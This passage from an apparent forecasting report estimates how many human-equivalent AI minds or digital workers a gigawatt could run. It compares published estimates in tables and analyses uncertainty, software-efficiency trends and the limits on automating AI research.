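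AI research has at least two such limits. First, some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each experiment takes something like faster chips. If a 1,000-hour project includes 50 hours of steps that must happen in order, even a million agents at human speed need at least 50 hours. Agents ten times faster could finish in five hours, if nothing else holds them up (own arithmetic).

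The other limit is coordination. Researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and decide which ideas to pursue. They can't try everything, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible versions of the model.

Trammell considers three possibilities for what happens after AI automates research:

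- If the amount of research that can be used at once grows as fast as the supply of researchers, progress accelerates as the standard models predict.
- If it grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less quickly.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

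He doesn't claim to know which is most likely, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring when additional agents start to duplicate work.

Trammell gives several good reasons to expect AI systems to work together better than people do. New copies of a model can start with the same knowledge as the others, without years of education or training on the job. They can share code and experiment logs directly, and they presumably won't leave to start rival companies. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI could produce a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But there would still be a limit, and a fast-growing population of AI researchers could eventually reach it.

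Identical copies are also likely to have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Fable 5 shows the problem on a small scale, since four attempts solved only slightly more tasks than one. Trammell expects developers to eventually make teams of AI systems more varied than human teams, but says they are much less varied today.

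These limits don't matter much yet for fully automated research, because AI still struggles to do research alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best result achieved 15% of that method's improvement, even though the agents used thousands of dollars of computing time. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely that Mythos could fully automate AI research.

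### Whether the counts are too high or too low

The counts may overstate AI labor, mainly because the quality of AI work is so uneven. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI narrowly, as AI that matches most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He thinks Fable 5.2 almost meets this definition, but finds that it still does much worse than people at important parts of many tasks. Most jobs also involve more than using a computer.

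Automating one part of a job can leave a person as the bottleneck on the rest. Ho gives the example of Epoch AI's podcast. Even if Claude could write better interview questions than the staff, the podcast would still need someone to ask good follow-up questions during the conversation. If AI did 90% of the hours in 10 million jobs, employers would still need the equivalent of a million full-time people to do the rest (own arithmetic).

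AI now does some tasks in fewer steps than people need. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how to solve problems in unfamiliar environments. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the ARC Prize Foundation reports that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Counts of human-equivalent minds that assume AI needs several tokens for each token of human thought would be too low for work like this.

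AI has also done things no person had managed. Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. Nobody knows how many days of human work those solutions would have taken, so there is no sensible way to include them in a count of digital workers.

The counts of human-equivalent minds are probably too high for most office jobs in late 2026, because employers still need people for the parts that AI does badly. The counts are more likely to be too low for work that software can check, where a model can make many attempts and keep only the ones that succeed.

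## How much each assumption changes the count

Allowing for failed tasks and for checking the work lowers the count of digital workers by less than a factor of ten, which is small compared with the differences between the counts. The table lists the main counts, from the fewest minds per gigawatt to the most. Carlsmith, like Sandberg and Bostrom, estimated operations without choosing hardware, so their rows assume a trillion FLOP per joule. The last two rows use Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The conversions are this report's own arithmetic.

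| Count | What stands for one mind | FLOP/s or tokens per mind | FLOP per joule | Minds per gigawatt | Watts per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krauss, 2015 | The mind's storage and processing | 4 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10⁷ | 0.0001 | 10 trillion |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, level 5 | An emulation with ion channels | 10²² | 10¹² | 0.1 | 10 billion |
| Stiefel and Coggan, 2023 | A detailed simulation, far slower than life | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.37 | 2.7 billion |
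| Boahen, 2006 | Synaptic events | 10¹⁶ | 10⁷ | 1 | 1 billion |
| Lu and colleagues, 2023 | A simulation with simple neurons | not given | not given | 1.2 to 2.2 | 460 to 830 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008, level 4 | An emulation with spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 10¹² | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Sharma, 2026 | A brain's processing rate | 10¹⁶ | 10¹² | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | One running frontier agent | not used | not used | 300,000 to 2.2 million | 450 to 3,400 |
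| Carlsmith, 2020 | Enough computation for a brain's tasks | 10¹⁵ | 10¹² | 1 million | 1,000 |
| Effective Altruism Forum post, 2026 | A day's work | 12 million tokens a day | not used | 1.2 million | 840 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | A day's work, on tasks AI can do | 2.7 million tokens a day | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 10 million | 96 |
| AA-AgentPerf, 2026 | One running DeepSeek agent | not used | not used | 25 million | 41 |
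| Bostrom, 2003 | A simulated person | 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 26 million | 38 |
| Dean, 2025 | A copy thinking at human speed | 13 tokens a second | not used | 32 to 83 million | 12 to 31 |
| Cannell, 2022 | A brain-like machine at its limit | not used | not used | 0.5 to 5 billion | 0.2 to 2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2023 | Enough computation, on 4-bit silicon at its limit | 10¹⁵ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 4.7 billion | 0.2 |
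| Landauer limit, 16 erasures per FLOP | Enough computation, on a perfect machine | 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ | 22 trillion | 0.00005 |

The AgentPerf row is lower than the 61 million that Wccftech reported. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) explains that the benchmark counts only the power used by the chips and their memory, not by other processors, networking or cooling. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the chips draw about 40% of an AI data center's power, so 61 million becomes about 25 million for a whole facility. Allowing for cooling alone gives 49 million, which still leaves out the other processors and networking. The top of the range for frontier agents uses the same benchmark and falls from 4.4 million to 2.2 million.

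Wccftech also gives 57.5 agents per chip, not far from the 48 in SemiAnalysis's test. At 57.5 agents per chip, the 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents in Epoch AI's forecast would need 33 million chips and 77 gigawatts, rather than 14 million chips and 39 gigawatts (own arithmetic). The count also depends on the speed target. At the slowest target, 20 tokens a second, Forkast reports 91,507 agents per megawatt, or about 37 million per gigawatt for a whole facility.

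Every row divides a supply of power by the power one mind draws, which depends on how many operations the mind needs and how efficiently the hardware performs them. Sharma's count is a billion times higher than Krauss's because Sharma assumes 40,000 times fewer operations per mind and hardware that is 25,000 times more efficient. Epoch AI's digital workers outnumber Sharma's brain-equivalents by a factor of 100, even though its estimate implies hardware about one-sixth as efficient. This is because a digital worker uses about 1/600 as much computation (own arithmetic).

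Averaging the rows would be a mistake because they use different meanings of "human-equivalent", such as an emulation of a particular person and a day's worth of coding. An uncertainty range makes sense only after choosing one meaning.

### One assumption at a time

The next table shows how the count changes as each assumption varies across its plausible range while the others stay fixed. The effect is in orders of magnitude, so 1 means a tenfold change in the count and 0.3 means a doubling (own arithmetic).

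| Assumption | Range | Effect on the count |
|---|---|---|
| Level of simulation detail | Levels 4 to 6, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s | 7 |
| Brain-equivalent compute | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 4 |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | 0.8 |
| AI's share of data center power | 5% to 30% | 0.8 |
| Number precision | 16 bits to 4 bits | 0.6 |
| Peak FLOP per joule at 8 bits | Blackwell to Rubin | 0.4 |
| Facility overhead (PUE) | 1.1 to 1.5 | 0.1 |
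| Energy supply | World electricity, 28,600 to 30,000 terawatt-hours | 0.02 |

The first two rows are alternatives, since the level of detail applies to a count of emulations and the brain's FLOP/s applies to a count of brain-equivalents. Either one affects the count more than all the remaining rows combined. Among the hardware terms, better measurements of utilization would reduce the uncertainty most. AI's share of the power matters only when the energy budget is that of a whole grid or country.

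FLOP per joule would rank much higher if the forecast had no date. A trillion FLOP per joule is 3.7 orders of magnitude below the 4-bit silicon limit, a gap nearly as wide as the range of brain estimates.

The energy supply is the most certain input. The IEA's and Shiller's figures for world electricity differ by 5%, as do the IEA's older and newer projections for data centers in 2030. Sharma also ranks power as the best-measured term and treats overhead as minor. Predictions of AI's future power supply are less certain. The IEA's 114 gigawatts for 2030 and the Europe 2031 forecast's 370 gigawatts differ by about a factor of three, though utilization is even more uncertain.

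### Combining the errors

Multiplying all the low values together, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the uncertainty. If the errors are independent, some will usually be too high while others are too low. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(minds) = log(power) + log(FLOP per joule) − log(FLOP/s per mind)

When independent quantities are added, their variances add too. Variance is the square of the spread, so the largest spread dominates the total. For example, an error of 2 orders of magnitude combined with one of 0.4 gives √(4 + 0.16) = 2.04, not 2.4.

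The example below applies this to a gigawatt of AI chips in 2026. It treats each range as a 90% interval and assumes the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The ranges are judgments based on the earlier estimates (own arithmetic).

| Input | Middle value | 90% range | Half-width, orders of magnitude | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s per mind | 10¹⁵ | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2.00 | 4.00 |
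| Utilization | 12% | 5% to 30% | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Number precision | 8 bits | 4 to 16 bits | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Peak FLOP per joule at 8 bits | 6 trillion | 4.2 to 8.6 trillion | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Chips' share of the site's power | 45% | 40% to 50% | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The middle values give a median of 10⁹ × 6 × 10¹² × 0.12 × 0.45 ÷ 10¹⁵, or about 320,000 minds per gigawatt at 3,100 watts each. That is a third of the round million, which assumes a trillion FLOP per joule and so requires new chips and high utilization. The squares of the half-widths add up to about 4.3, and the square root gives a combined half-width of 2.07 orders of magnitude. On these assumptions, one gigawatt could run between 2,700 and 37 million minds, with 90% confidence. Adding the half-widths directly would give a range from 400 minds to 250 million.

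The brain estimate contributes 94% of the variance. Fixing it at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would narrow the range to between 100,000 and 1 million minds, while fixing every hardware assumption instead would still leave a range of 3,200 to 32 million.

The low end of the count may be too high, because a bell curve with this spread gives almost no chance of a requirement above 10²¹ FLOP/s, while Carlsmith said only that the chance was under 10%.

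Sharma gives a similar joint uncertainty, 1.5 to 2 orders of magnitude in either direction, but builds it from different component ranges. The paper uses one order of magnitude either way for the brain and 5% to 30% for AI's share. Taking the square root of the summed squares of the half-widths gives about 1.1 orders of magnitude, while adding the half-widths directly gives 1.4 (own arithmetic). Sharma's total is therefore cautious for these inputs, but the brain range is narrower than Carlsmith's. The paper later raises the top of that range from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, two orders of magnitude above the central figure, so 2 is the safer value to use.

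Epoch AI's interval for the number of digital workers, 400,000 to 300 million, has a half-width of 1.4 orders of magnitude (own arithmetic). Counting work leaves less uncertainty than counting minds because it doesn't require an estimate of the brain's computation.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Suppose a gigawatt is equally likely to run 10,000, 1 million or 100 million minds. The median is 1 million, but the mean is about 34 million, nearly all of it from the highest possibility. Errors that are symmetric on a logarithmic scale always put the mean above the median, because multiplying the median by 100 adds 99 million minds, while dividing it by 100 removes only 990,000.

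For a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean equals the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. Here σ is 2.9, so the mean is about 66 times the median, or 21 million minds per gigawatt. The true count would have a 93% chance of being below this mean (own arithmetic).

The mean of 21 million is also sensitive to the range assumed for the brain estimate. Half of it comes from counts above 1.4 billion minds per gigawatt, which at the middle hardware values require a brain that needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s or less. That threshold is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's low figure. Spreading the brain estimate evenly across the orders of magnitude from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, with no probability outside that range, lowers the mean to 4.6 million and leaves the median at 320,000 (own arithmetic).

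Averaging watts per mind gives yet another answer. The mean is about 200,000 watts, at which a gigawatt would run 5,000 minds instead of 21 million. The median avoids this problem because the median number of minds and the median watts per mind describe the same case.

The median and its range are the right figures to quote for most purposes, including estimating how many minds a particular data center could probably run. The mean number of minds suits questions where the stakes grow in proportion to that number, such as the expected amount of suffering if the minds could suffer. Estimating the expected energy bill for a fixed number of minds requires the mean watts per mind. A report that gives either mean also has to describe the shape of the upper tail.

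The mean can also describe a different kind of future from the median. In Shiller's median case, most digital minds are virtual friends and other consumer products, but simulated people and office workers raise his mean.

### Assumptions that move together

Adding the squares of the errors is valid only if the errors are independent, and several of these aren't. The estimate of the brain's computation also determines how efficient the brain appears to be. This doesn't affect a count that uses measured chip efficiency, but it does affect a forecast in which chips become as efficient as the brain. Once they do, a gigawatt runs 50 million minds whatever the estimate is, because the estimate cancels out. Its uncertainty then applies to the date when chips reach that efficiency, and a forecaster who includes it in both the count and the date counts it twice.

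Number precision has the opposite effect. Minds that need more FLOP/s probably also need longer numbers, so the two errors push the count in the same direction. If they are perfectly correlated, their half-widths add to 2.3 orders of magnitude, and the 90% range for the gigawatt widens to between 1,500 and 70 million minds (own arithmetic).

Software can change FLOP per token and utilization together. Kimi K2.6's compressed cache raises the FLOP per token, but the chips do some of the extra computation in time they would otherwise spend waiting for data, so a gigawatt can still run more agents.

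AI companies can also use more computation in training so that a model needs less to run. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2026 paper, cites an estimate that a model trained with 10 to 100 times more computation can need only about a tenth as much to run at the same level of performance. This reduces the FLOP per digital worker, but it leaves the company less power to run those workers, at least during training.

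### How fast software is improving

Better software lets the same chips do more work, and software has recently improved faster than chips. According to the newest estimate, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the computation needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 3.22 a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75).

That number comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025). *The Price of Progress* tracks the cost of running models with similar scores on benchmarks from April 2024 to late 2025. To separate technical progress from price competition, they used only open models. Any company can host these, so they can't easily be sold at a large markup. Dividing out the fall in hardware prices left a gain of about threefold a year. Because they priced whole benchmark runs, a model that is cheap per token but writes many more tokens doesn't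 count as progress.

Research on training gives a similar rate. One estimate in the 2026 paper is that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level halves every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain a year (own arithmetic). Direct measurements of energy use suggest slower progress in running models. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that found a 3.1-fold gain on fixed hardware from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold a year if that covers two full years. Because the number of minds per gigawatt depends on energy use, the true rate could well be in the lower half of the interval.

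The 13-fold annual fall in prices would be a poor substitute for the 3.22-fold software gain. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the price of a given benchmark score falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors reach it. Better hardware also lowers prices. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen 49% a year. Multiplied by the software gain, that explains a 4.8-fold annual fall in price (own arithmetic), close to the 4.7-fold rate that Roodman and Bye find for older levels of performance.

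One year of software progress would raise Epoch AI's 2025 count from 10 million digital workers per gigawatt to about 32 million, with a range of 15 to 68 million. If the same rate held for four years, the count would grow about 110-fold, with a range of 6-fold to 2,100-fold (own arithmetic). Uncertainty about software would then span 2.6 orders of magnitude, more than the uncertainty from any of the hardware assumptions for 2026.

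These gains apply to work of fixed difficulty. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose over time, because newer models were larger and reasoned at greater length. If employers always want the best model, the number of workers per gigawatt might barely grow, and each worker would become more capable instead.

Multiplying the brain-based count by software progress would also be wrong, because Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s already assumes the right software. Better software would make that count easier to reach but wouldn't raise it.

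### How many years a tenfold error is worth

If a mind needs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, chips have to become ten times more efficient to run the same number of minds on the same power. This takes log(10) ÷ log(yearly growth factor) years, which is 6.8 years if efficiency grows 40% a year and 9 years if it grows 29%. Making up for a hundredfold error would take 14 to 18 years, by which time 16-bit chips would be close to the silicon limit.

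This makes forecasts for a fixed power supply very sensitive to the brain figure. A count that starts at a million minds per gigawatt in late 2026 and grows 40% a year reaches 10 million in 2033, while one that starts at 100,000 takes until 2040 (own arithmetic).

Forecasts of the total number of minds are less sensitive, because companies are also building more data centers. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which is enough to offset a tenfold error in 2.5 years. For digital workers doing a fixed set of tasks, if software improves 3.22-fold and hardware 40% each year, the number that a single gigawatt can run grows enough to offset the error in about a year and a half (own arithmetic).

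A delay like that matters more for some forecasts than for others. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, so even if the low estimate of 400,000 digital workers were ten times too high, digital workers would still outnumber those staff four to one. But the world's working population is about a hundred times larger than Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers. If computing power for digital workers grows 2.5-fold a year and nothing else changes, their number will match the working population in five years. A tenfold error in the starting count would shorten or lengthen that by two and a half years (own arithmetic).
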